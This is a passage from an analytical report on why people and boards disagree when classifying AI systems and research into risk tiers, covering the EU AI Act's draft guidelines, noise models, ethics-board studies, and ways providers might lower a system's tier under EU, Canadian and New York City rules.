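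The study measured difficulty and confidence rather than agreement. Participants classified different systems, so nobody can calculate how often two of them would have put the same system in the same tier. The researchers saw misclassifications in the observed sessions but did not report how many. They also concluded that the tool's support features made classifications more consistent, but their data can't show this because they had no comparison group without those features and no system that several people classified.

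The 31% figure also doesn't measure how many people got the wrong tier. Someone who struggles with "safety component" may look it up and answer correctly, while a colleague who relies on the machinery definition may answer wrongly without finding the question difficult. All the Delft participants liked their decision tree too, even though it lowered agreement on the hard cases. The Siemens study is best read as evidence of where classifiers are likely to disagree. A follow-up could give ten of its users the same train software and compare their answers to each question.

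### Trained readers and the same legal text

A related paper by some of the same researchers, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, does measure agreement, although on a different task. The researchers split Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which set out the requirements for high-risk systems, into 87 duties. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified each duty as addressing a risk specific to AI, requiring an organizational process or requiring a document. They chose a main category for each duty and could add another.

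The distinctions can be hard to apply. Article 9 requires providers to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. This is clearly a process, but the word "document" also makes it a duty to keep records. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for all four raters, and the lowest and highest kappa between any two of them.

| Question | All four raters | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
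|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty address an AI-specific risk? | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Does it require a process? | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Does it require a document? | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Which is its main category? | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The four raters' agreement on the main category was 0.69, just above the minimum of 0.67 that content analysts accept for tentative conclusions. This was much higher than the alphas of 0.09 to 0.44 in the Delft experiment. The four had a written codebook with definitions and decision rules, and had practised on 21 of the duties. After each practice round, they compared answers and revised the codebook, until every category reached a kappa of at least 0.61.

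Those 21 duties were also among the final 87, so the raters had already discussed almost a quarter of the material. The published kappas may therefore overstate how well they would agree on duties they had never seen. The raters also worked at the same institution and had similar training, so lawyers from another company might have read the codebook differently. The researchers point out that agreement within such a group does not show that the answers are right.

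Even with training and a detailed codebook, one pair of raters reached a kappa of only 0.46 on whether a duty addressed an AI-specific risk. Much of high-risk classification requires a similar judgment, because someone must decide how words such as "safety" and "significant" apply to a product. The raters sorted duties rather than AI systems, so their kappas can't predict how often companies would agree on a tier. They do suggest that training and a detailed codebook will not remove disagreement over such terms.

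### The Commission's draft guidelines

The draft guidelines are the European Commission's main answer to these problems so far. They offer definitions and examples, the two kinds of help that the Siemens users opened most often. Several of the definitions directly address mistakes seen in that study. For instance, the Commission says that only the AI Act's definition of "safety component" counts when classifying a system, regardless of how machinery law defines the term.

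One of its examples is software that adjusts the burner in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Judged only by its purpose, which is efficiency, the software wouldn't be a safety component, but the Commission also considers what happens if it fails. If the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, the software is a safety component. Software that just decides when the heating comes on is not, because a failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

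The example shows that a provider can't avoid the category just by describing its product as an energy saver. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the Act, applies a similar test to components that serve only efficiency or convenience.

Classifiers still have to decide how likely the danger must be. The Commission says it must be more than a theoretical possibility. If the appliance has a separate valve that cuts off the gas, one engineer might call an explosion theoretical, while another might object that valves can fail. The heating scheduler's classification is also uncertain. A cold house is uncomfortable for most people but can be dangerous for a frail person, and the Commission warns that some thermostats could count as safety components, depending on their design and on how they might foreseeably affect vulnerable users.

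Even if the burner software is a safety component, its tier also depends on whether the appliance needs third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official technical standards, and require an outside check otherwise. In the draft, the Commission resolves a common doubt by treating such a product as meeting the third-party condition even if the manufacturer chooses the self-check. Two manufacturers of the same toy therefore can't end up in different tiers just because one of them hired an outside assessor. But people classifying a system must still find the right product law and understand its procedures, which nine of the Siemens users found difficult.

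The examples on electricity grids are less successful. The European Commission classifies software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load, keeping the grid stable or shutting it down. But it says software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decisions. It also says software that warns the control centre of an impending outage, so that staff can switch loads in time, is not high-risk.

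In all three cases the software informs people who decide what to do. The Commission may intend to separate tools essential to running the grid from those that are merely useful, but switching loads to prevent an outage sounds like a decision about distributing load. The provider of a tool that warns of instability could find an example to support either tier.

The draft is also inconsistent about backup systems. It classifies a road maintenance tool as not high-risk, partly because the tool is only one precaution among several and the roads can operate without it. But it classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though the Commission describes that system as an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button, that isn't needed to manage the bridge. The bridge system warns of immediate danger while the maintenance tool deals with gradual wear,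 which may explain the difference, but the draft also lists detecting worn parts of infrastructure as a safety function. Two careful readers could therefore use the draft to place the same new maintenance product in different tiers.

Examples are likely to improve agreement on products that closely resemble them, such as the two kinds of shift planner. They may not help much with products that fall between two examples. Each new explanation can also introduce a new vague term. The Siemens researchers noticed such a term in earlier Commission guidance on what counts as an AI system. The guidance excludes some software because of its "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust its output, but doesn't define how limited that capacity has to be.

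Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published them on 19 May. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), remarked on the awkward timing, since industry received the guidance it had been asking for in the same week that the EU postponed the deadlines for the rules by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. William Fry says the consultation ends on 23 June, while the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) says 23 July and expected a final version by the end of the year.

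The final guidelines had not appeared by early December 2026. They will need to take account of the Digital Omnibus, which changed the rules for machinery, a product type the draft uses as an example. They will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them anyway, so a provider whose product matches an example has good reason to use the tier given there. A provider whose product falls between two examples can ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or a national authority, but remains responsible for the classification.

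## Differences between the people and boards who judge

Two reviewers can know the same facts about an AI system, read the rule the same way and still put the system in different tiers. One may be stricter in general, worry more about a particular kind of harm, or have judged the case on a bad day. In *Noise*, a summary of their book with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise. How much disagreement it causes depends heavily on how many systems are close to the line between two tiers.

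### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sibony and Sunstein explain the types of noise with two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. Level noise is the difference between the judges' average sentences. Pattern noise is the difference in how they would rank the ten offenders, which might arise if Judge B is usually lenient but not when the victim was vulnerable. Occasion noise is the change in one judge's decisions from day to day, for example because of tiredness or hurry.

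An AI system's classification can depend on how strict the reviewer is, which risks they focus on, and when they review it. A compliance officer who flags 30 of 100 systems is stricter than a colleague who flags 10 of them. Two officers who each flag 20 are equally strict, but one might mostly flag tools that affect children and the other tools that affect jobs. An officer who clears a tool late on a Friday might have flagged it on Monday.

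Judgments can vary widely from person to person. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In another study, insurance underwriters differed five times as much as their executives had expected.

In an article for cancer specialists, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formulas that connect these quantities:

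mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, which everyone's judgments share. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Suppose reviewers score the risk of AI systems from 0 to 100, with level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8. Total noise is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 points. Training that made every reviewer equally strict would remove the level noise, but total noise would fall only to 8 points. Sibony and Sunstein say pattern noise is often the largest type, so correcting for strictness may leave most of the disagreement in place.

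An organization can measure the types of noise separately by having several people rate the same cases, some of them twice. Differences between people's average scores show level noise, and differences between one person's two ratings of the same case show occasion noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied part of this method to the human answers in two tests for AI models. It found enough level and pattern noise to change the estimated performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount. An answer key for AI risk tiers written by a few people would have the same problem.

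Replacing people with a fixed formula removes occasion noise, but using a language model may not, because its answers can vary between runs.

### Why borderline systems cause most of the disagreement

A simple model shows how much disagreement random error can produce. Suppose each system has a true amount of risk, and a system counts as high-risk under the rule if that amount is above a set line. A reviewer sees the true risk plus a random error, and says "high" if the total is above the line. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s.

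Let p be the chance that a reviewer rates a particular system "high". Two independent reviewers disagree if one rates it "high" and the other doesn't. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

| Distance of the system's true risk from the line | Chance that one reviewer picks the wrong side | Chance that two reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|
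| On the line | No wrong side | 50% |
| Half of s | 31% | 43% |
| One s | 16% | 27% |
| Two s | 2% | 4% |
| Three s | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. The third row matches a real case from Shah and colleagues' survey, in which 84% of the ethics board chairs who rated a sedated lumbar puncture in healthy children put it in the top tier. In this model, the procedure is therefore one s above the line, and two of those chairs picked at random would disagree about it 27% of the time.

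An organization's overall disagreement depends on how many of its systems are in each row. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 systems are on the line, 20 are one s away and 70 are three s away. Two reviewers would disagree on about 11 of them. If another company has two systems on the line, eight at one s and 90 at three s, the same reviewers would disagree on about three. The second company's process would look much more reliable, though the companies differ only in their systems.

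If systems are spread evenly around the line, the total number of disagreements is simpler to estimate. Two reviewers' errors differ by 1.13 s on average, so if each interval of width s on the risk scale contains ten systems, the reviewers will disagree on about 11 systems. Halving s would halve that number. Even if reviewers' judgment doesn't improve, lawmakers could reduce disagreement by drawing the line where few systems fall.

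The model relies on risk being a single quantity with a true value. This is reasonable if reviewers are estimating how often a tool makes mistakes. It is less reasonable if they are deciding whether a wrongly rejected job application is worse than a leaked medical record, because there may be no single correct answer for both reviewers to estimate.

### Averaging several reviewers

Averaging the scores of several independent reviewers partly cancels their random errors. The spread of the average is s divided by the square root of the number of reviewers, so four reviewers halve it. A system one s from the line is then two of these smaller spreads away. Two teams of four would disagree on it about 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two individuals.

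Each further halving of the noise requires averaging the judgments of four times as many people. Even then, two teams of any size would still disagree half the time about a system exactly on the line between two tiers. Asking the same reviewer again on another day requires fewer people, but it averages out only occasion noise.

Some hospitals ask five or six doctors for an opinion and take either the majority view or the average, according to Sibony and Sunstein. In the model, teams agree more often when they average. If the system is one s from the line, two teams of three disagree about 13% of the time when they vote and 8% when they average their scores, because a vote counts someone who is barely over the line the same as someone who is certain.

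Averaging works this well only if the reviewers are independent. Wahid and colleagues warn that specialists who discuss a cancer case can influence one another and spread an error through the group. If half the variance in a team's errors is shared by its members, perhaps because everyone follows the first speaker, two teams of four would disagree 18% of the time instead of 4%. Wahid and colleagues suggest that members write down their recommendations before the discussion, though this takes clinicians' time.

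The members of one board can also all be stricter than the members of another, and averaging each board's scores can't remove that difference. Suppose the strict board's members draw the line one s lower than the lenient board's members, and a system's true risk is midway between the two lines. A member of the strict board will call the system high-risk 69% of the time and a member of the lenient board 31% of the time, so the two will disagree 57% of the time. If each board averages the scores of four members, the strict board will call the system high-risk 84% of the time and the lenient board 16% of the time, so the boards will disagree 73% of the time.

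Averaging makes the disagreement worse here because it removes random errors that had sometimes led the boards to the same answer. A company that adds people to its classification committee may likewise get steadier results that are no closer to its competitors'. A team needs members from different organizations to average out differences in strictness.

### Causes of disagreement between ethics boards

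*How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman, 2011) reports two-hour telephone interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members of research ethics boards (IRBs) at 34 American institutions. They all favoured keeping local boards, and several argued that only a local board could reflect its community's values. Yet none gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed. One rural chair said local people were more reluctant to join studies than people in the city, but attributed this to less familiarity with research and, for some, a three-hour drive.

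The differences the interviewees described had more to do with the chair, the most vocal members and the institution's history. Some boards were more cautious because federal officials had audited or shut down research at their institution, or because they feared officials would. This caution affects every member and every study, so it is level noise that a larger board wouldn't average out.

After a vice-dean tried to use the position to get a study approved, one board looked more carefully at that researcher's later applications. This reaction is closer to pattern noise, since it depends on who applies. Klitzman also thought some differences between boards might be "relatively random", with no clear cause.

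Local boards sometimes had better information too. One interviewee described a study meant to help young mothers who lacked family support. The local board knew that the chosen hospital accepted only private patients, so the study would not reach the poorer mothers who might benefit most. A distant board might not have known this, and if it had decided differently as a result, the disagreement would have come from missing information rather than noise.

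Klitzman did not watch any boards at work or read their records. The interviewees also had a stake in keeping local boards, since some of their pay came from this work. The interviews are good evidence of what can make boards differ but can't show how much each cause contributes.

Laura Stark, who studies how ethics boards make decisions, suggested another cause at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. Stark found that members rarely reasoned from the federal rules and usually compared a new protocol with ones they had already decided on. Two boards with different past cases could each be consistent from year to year and still disagree with each other. On a board with high turnover, members who don't remember its earlier decisions may treat similar studies differently.

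Stark proposed sharing past decisions, as New Zealand's University of Otago does in a public archive. Companies that classify AI systems could also come to follow their own precedents. If a company's first hiring tool received an exemption, staff might compare the next one with that tool instead of with the law.

Panels in the same institution also disagree. Severance Hospital in Seoul gave identical protocols to several of its panels without telling the members. Noh, Park and colleagues (2020) analysed eight of these tests in *The Blind Review*. The panels reached the same decision in 44% of comparisons in 2010 and 48% in 2014–2018. They worked under the same hospital procedures, so differences in local rules can't explain the disagreements. However, the panels were choosing between outcomes such as approval and deferral, not risk tiers. Staff had also picked some protocols because they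 raised issues without settled guidance, such as AI software, and the threshold model predicts more disagreement on cases like these.

Noh and colleagues link the rise in agreement to the panels' growing experience, but their data don't establish this. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 17% to 100% for 2010 and from 27% to 71% for the later period, and the panels reviewed different protocols in the two periods. The study also reports that longer-serving members reviewed protocols more thoroughly. It calls this result statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.09 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

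Experts can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the tier. In the final round of *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk through software*, all 13 experts agreed that any study of existing records carries some risk of a data breach, and 12 agreed that people face privacy risks from linked data in ordinary life. But eight agreed that a study using only identifiable records is therefore minimal risk, while three disagreed and two were neutral.

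Their answers depended on the kind of data. For ordinary health records, 11 of the 13 experts disagreed that the risk was more than minimal, and two were neutral. For sensitive records, such as those on HIV or mental health, six of the 11 who answered thought the risk was more than minimal, two disagreed and three were neutral. Two randomly chosen experts would give the same kind of answer 72% of the time for ordinary records but only 35% of the time for sensitive ones.

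In the threshold model, sensitive data moves the study closer to the threshold. The experts may also have differed over values, since two people can agree on how likely a leak is but disagree on how bad it would be to expose someone's HIV status. Seeing summaries of one another's comments in earlier rounds had not been enough to settle the question.

The comparison with daily life involves a value judgment too. If data breaches become more common, more research will count as minimal risk, even though it is no safer. An expert could accept every figure about breaches and still object to giving a study a lower tier just because companies protect data badly.

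### Whether disagreement is a fault

In the Harvard Medical School essay *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen defends some differences between ethics boards. Allen argues that boards can reasonably weigh the same harm differently for different people. Losing the ability to do strenuous exercise, for example, may matter more to soldiers than to elderly patients. Allen also considers some moral disagreement between boards legitimate, and thinks the real problem is that boards rarely publish their reasons. This defence does not cover boards that misunderstand the rules or that understate risks for financial reasons.

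The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* reports Kahneman's view that some systems are supposed to speak with "one voice". A criminal sentence should depend on the crime, not on which judge hears the case. On this view, similar cases should be treated alike, and a person who gets a worse result because of who decided has a legitimate complaint.

*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for people who regularly make complex moral decisions. They can follow a fixed procedure, which guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant facts, or use discretion, which lets them consider those facts but produces inconsistent decisions.

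Allen's example of the soldiers is only a weak exception to equal treatment, because the same injury has different consequences for soldiers and for elderly patients, so the two boards are judging different kinds of cases. A tier rule could account for such differences and still be consistent if every classifier applied it the same way to the same group. The EU's list of high-risk uses mostly doesn't distinguish between groups of people. For example, it includes software that ranks job applicants, whether they are soldiers or pensioners.

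The argument from moral disagreement is weaker for AI tiers than for ethics boards. Unlike an ethics board, a company that classifies its own hiring software weighs possible harm to applicants against its own costs, and the applicants have no say. Under the law, providers can use moral judgment to interpret terms such as "significant risk", but they don't have to decide how much fair hiring matters.

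Equal treatment matters more when a tier brings legal duties. Suppose two vendors sell nearly identical software for ranking applicants, and only one classifies it as high-risk. The high-risk duties protect applicants ranked by that vendor's product but may not protect those ranked by the other, and applicants can't choose which software an employer uses. The stricter vendor also bears costs that its competitor avoids.

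Equal treatment doesn't guarantee the right tier, since both vendors could wrongly exempt their software. A uniform rule can also be too crude, as the dilemma suggests.

When tiers determine legal duties, the case for consistency is stronger than the case for letting tiers vary with the values of those who assign them. A company that takes a particular harm more seriously than the law does can still act on its values by adding safeguards without changing the tier. Much of the variation also has little to do with values. A tier should not depend on whether the reviewer was tired, and a board that is strict because it fears an audit is protecting its institution more than its participants.

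Some disagreement will remain whatever the rule. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* regards some variation as normal because of the nature of the ethical problems and the small size of each board. It expects most boards to recognize a plainly unethical study, and notes that the reported differences are in how boards refine acceptable ones. A company could apply the same distinction to its classifiers, treating disagreement over a plainly listed use such as CV ranking as a failure of competence and getting more opinions when they disagree over a boundary case.

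### One board for every site

The United States has dealt with disagreement between boards mainly by reducing the number of boards that review each study. Kim explains in *Comparison and Implications of Single Institutional Review Board* that the single-board rule of 2020 applies regardless of how many institutions take part. A study at twenty hospitals therefore now normally gets one risk rating instead of twenty.

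Using one central board guarantees that hospitals agree on a study's rating, but the rating may still be wrong. Suppose a study's true risk is one s above the line for minimal risk, and a central board is no more accurate than a local one. Each board then has a 16% chance of rating the study too low. If twenty hospitals each used their own board, about three would underrate the study, whereas if they shared one board, there is a 16% chance that all twenty would. The expected number of hospitals with the wrong rating is the same in both cases.

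Comparing separate reviews can also show that a case is close, which a single review does not. For example, three boards might rate a study minimal risk while seventeen disagree.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a ready-made hiring product classifies it once, and every employer that uses it as intended relies on that tier. The employers will therefore all agree on the tier, but if the provider wrongly claims an exemption, the mistake affects every applicant the product ranks.

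Central boards also differ from each other. Several of Klitzman's interviewees praised the national board for adult cancer trials and thought less of its counterpart for children's trials. One chair refused to use the children's board because of its poor quality and complained that its consent forms were full of charts and jargon. Another described a city-wide board that was stricter than the institution's own and whose members brought four pages of handwritten notes on a very small study. Two similar studies could still get different ratings from different central boards.

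A central board may be more accurate if it has better experts or more information. Pearl O'Rourke, of Harvard Medical School, told the National Academies workshop that a single board sees the adverse events from every site. O'Rourke had worked with such a board for NeuroNEXT, a network of about 25 medical centres that study rare neurological diseases. Each site could raise local concerns before the board met. A site that still disagreed afterwards could refuse to join the study on the approved terms, instead of giving it a different rating.

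The arrangement was also hard to set up. The centres, about 25 of them, needed 57 agreements on who was responsible for what, and after the first review some centres still wanted their own board's approval. O'Rourke thought single review could improve efficiency and perhaps quality, but called a requirement to use it for all multi-site research "unconscionable".

There is little evidence on whether central boards make better decisions. Klitzman cites a study which found that central boards saved time and money, but the study did not assess the quality of their reviews. For *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues (2020) asked 49 single boards to take part in research on how they work. Only ten let the researchers observe a meeting, and another ten gave only interviews. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part in some way, compared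 with seven of the 30 commercial boards. Klitzman and colleagues report that the four largest commercial boards all refused.

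## How organizations can move a system into a lower tier

A company that classifies its own product has a financial reason to choose too low a tier, whereas a tired or unusually strict reviewer can err as easily in either direction. If the product is high-risk, the company pays for the conformity assessment, documentation and risk management, while much of the harm from a wrong classification falls on other people, such as job applicants. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that providers and deployers have an incentive to seek lower tiers. They add that regulators may want the higher tier because it lets them scrutinize the system more.

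The threat of a fine reduces this incentive but may not remove it. For small companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. Suppose a small vendor has a yearly turnover of €10 million and the high-risk duties would cost it €100,000. Its maximum fine is €300,000. If it skips the duties and is caught, it pays the fine and still has to comply, at a total cost of €400,000. On these figures alone, skipping the duties is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 25%. Lost customers and a damaged reputation would lower that threshold, while a fine below the maximum would raise it.

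### Honest error, favourable reading and deliberate evasion

A tier can be too low for three reasons. For example, a vendor might wrongly exempt a tool for handling CVs. In an honest error, the compliance officer doesn't know that the tool shows recruiters the best matches first. In a favourable reading, the officer knows this but decides that sorting by match is only search, an interpretation the officer might have rejected for a competitor's product. In deliberate evasion, the officer knows that the tool ranks people and deletes the word "ranking" from the documentation.

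The direction of the errors can help show why systems were put in the wrong tier. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are high-risk, and a careless but neutral reviewer gets 10% of each group wrong. The reviewer will put nine systems too high and only one too low, because there are far more low-risk systems. If an audit found nine too low and one too high, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

Vendors could put their systems in too low a tier without any bad intent if they share a misunderstanding, such as the belief that a human override takes a system out of the high-risk tier. People with nothing to gain from a lower tier can also make this error. In the Delft experiment, four of the eight people who used the decision tree put the emotion recognition system in the limited-risk tier, below the correct one. The best comparison would be to have outsiders classify the same systems from the same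 documents. If the vendors' tiers were consistently lower, self-interest would be a more likely cause.

When a scheme uses scores, researchers can also look for bunching just below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, and 12 systems score between 46% and 50% but only three between 51% and 55%, somebody may have adjusted the answers to keep systems in the lower tier. But an organization might also have made its system safer to qualify for that tier, which is what the scheme is meant to encourage. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to check whether the system changed or only the answers did.

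A favourable reading and deliberate evasion both lower the tier, so neither test separates them. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what people knew, such as earlier drafts of the assessment or sales material that promises a feature the assessment omits.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The AI Act's main route out of the high-risk tier is Article 6(3). It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, not to safety components of regulated products. A provider can exempt a listed system that meets any of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

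| Condition | May qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling an applicant's documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking officials' completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
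| It prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

The third condition allows a system the most influence. The system's output can lead someone to change a decision, but only after a proper human review of both the original evidence and the discrepancy the system found. Adding a human reviewer to a system that meets none of the conditions does not exempt it.

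According to the European Commission, the list of conditions is exhaustive, and providers should read it narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. To exempt a ranking tool, a provider must therefore show that the tool performs one of the listed tasks and does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, rather than simply that harm is unlikely.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets a condition for moving to a lower tier. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgment or prediction about them.

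A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person the decision is about. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from a company's past hiring patterns. Such a tool could meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics to explain the departures, it profiles them and is high-risk. A vendor that thinks only about job applicants could miss this.

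### Documentation, registration and penalties

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system. The European Commission expects the assessment to state the system's intended purpose, which listed use it falls under, which condition applies and why, and why it does no profiling. National authorities can ask for the document at any time.

The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but lawmakers kept it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They did shorten the form, deleting the short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. Statewatch's *Annex II* gives the original wording of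 both entries.

The database entry will still state the intended purpose and the condition the provider relied on. A journalist or a rival company could learn that a provider considers its hiring tool "preparatory", but not why, because the provider has to show the assessment containing its reasoning only to the authorities. Researchers could count how often providers use each condition and compare the stated purpose with the provider's advertising.

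Under Article 80, an authority that suspects a system was wrongly exempted from the high-risk rules can evaluate it and order the provider to comply. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules, it can also fine the provider. The 2026 amendments did not change this article.

The provider's intention therefore affects the penalty. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time can expect an order rather than a fine. One that chose a favourable reading will probably claim it made an honest mistake too, and its assessment may support that claim because it sets out a legal argument for the lower tier. An authority could prove evasion more easily if the provider's assessment left out a feature that its engineers had documented elsewhere.

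### Choosing a convenient measure of risk

Some other parts of the Act, such as the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, require an estimate of how likely harm is. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers could choose whichever interpretation of probability or severity suits them.

One choice that can affect a system's tier is whether to measure risk per conversation or per year. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a user in one of every 100,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a year. Its provider could report a 0.001% chance of harm per conversation. Using the same rate, a regulator could report that ten users are expected to be harmed each year and that at least one case is almost certain.

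Providers also choose how much to test, which can affect the estimated risk. If a provider runs 300 test conversations and sees no harm, one common method estimates the risk at zero, but the true rate could be as high as about 1% by the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 10,000 cases of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider that uses the zero estimate has a reason to collect as little data as possible. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder to report only the most favorable one.

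Multiplying probability by severity can also hide a serious risk, because an extreme but very unlikely harm may get a low score. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies assessing severity first, and probability only for systems that could do serious harm. They base their argument about risk hacking on incentives and give no examples of companies that have done it.

### Rewording a purpose or splitting a product

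Because a system's tier under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, a vendor may be able to change the tier by rewording that purpose. For example, a tool that processes job interviews could have three versions. The first produces a transcript, the second groups the candidate's answers under the employer's selection criteria, and the third also marks each answer "strong" or "weak". Transcribing the interview is probably a procedural or preparatory task, while marking the answers is clearly an evaluation of the candidate. The vendor could describe the second version as "formatting" or as "structured candidate assessment" without changing any code.

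A vendor can move a product into a lower tier by changing the product or by changing only its description. If the vendor removes the marks, recruiters have to judge the answers themselves, and the lower tier may be correct. An outsider who sees only that the product moved from high-risk to exempt can't tell which kind of change the vendor made.

Sometimes a real change to a system lowers its tier but does little for the people it affects. The European Commission says software scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a "natural person" if it uses only business data. A vendor could therefore move its software out of the high-risk tier by dropping the owner's household income from the inputs. The owner would have more privacy but could still lose the loan because of a wrong score.

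The 2026 amendments give the provider's own description more weight on the product safety route. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, a component has a safety function when its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. As with the gas burner software, a manufacturer could not lower a warning feature's tier by describing it as user assistance if its failure would endanger people.

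Splitting a product into modules might also move it into a lower tier. A vendor could divide its CV-ranking software into a module that extracts qualifications, one that compares them with the job description and one that sorts the results. Taken alone, the extraction module appears to perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission says it will assess such modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and that an exemption for one module then no longer applies. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a high-risk task together. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape the output that influences the decision.

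This rule works best when one vendor sells all the parts. If an employer buys the three modules from three companies and connects them, each company may have described its own module accurately, and an authority that checked only the vendors' documents would find nothing wrong. But the employer has created the ranking system and may be its provider under Article 25, perhaps without realizing it.

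The classification rules for Annex III uses don't apply until December 2027, so no enforcement decisions yet show how often providers try to move their systems into a lower tier.

### Canada's mitigation discount

In Canada, the effect of a few answers on the tier is easy to calculate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the federal questionnaire, expresses a system's risk score as a percentage of the available points. A score of up to 25% gives Level I, 26–50% gives Level II, 51–75% gives Level III and anything higher gives Level IV. Departments earn points on other questions for mitigation, such as documented processes for testing data for bias. The raw risk score falls by 15% if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and otherwise stays the same.

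A system with a raw score of 58% and strong mitigation gets an adjusted score of 58% × 0.85 = 49.3% and drops from Level III to Level II.

| Raw risk score | Mitigation points earned | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 79% | 58% | III |
| 58% | 80% | 49.3% | II |
| 60% | 100% | 51% | III |
| 88% | 80% | 74.8% | III instead of IV |

The top two rows could differ by a single answer about mitigation. The discount takes a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is at most 58.8% (50 divided by 0.85). The limit is 29.4% for a drop from Level II to Level I and 88.2% for a drop from Level IV to Level III. If raw scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the discount could change the level of about 26% of systems.

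At Level III, a human must make the final decision, while at Level II the system can decide without direct human involvement. A department could therefore avoid having a person make each decision by documenting enough other safeguards. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but departments first answer the questionnaire while designing the system, when some safeguards are still only planned.

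Canada requires departments to publish their results, so researchers could check whether unusually many systems have raw scores between 51% and 58.8% and mitigation scores just above 80%. They would then need to check whether the promised safeguards exist. The scoring rule alone shows only that a department could lower its level this way.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test the tool each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

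The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, the tool is covered. If the employer reverses these weights, which outsiders can't see, the tool is no longer covered, even though its score can still decide who gets the job.

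For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Where documents were missing, the employer may have used no such tool, decided that its tool wasn't covered, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call these cases "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the absence is lawful.

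Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which meets a common rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. The tools in use may generally meet that standard, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply. Choosing between these explanations would require data on the employers that published nothing.

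In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Complaints are unlikely to expose an employer that gives no notice, because its applicants may not know that it used a tool.

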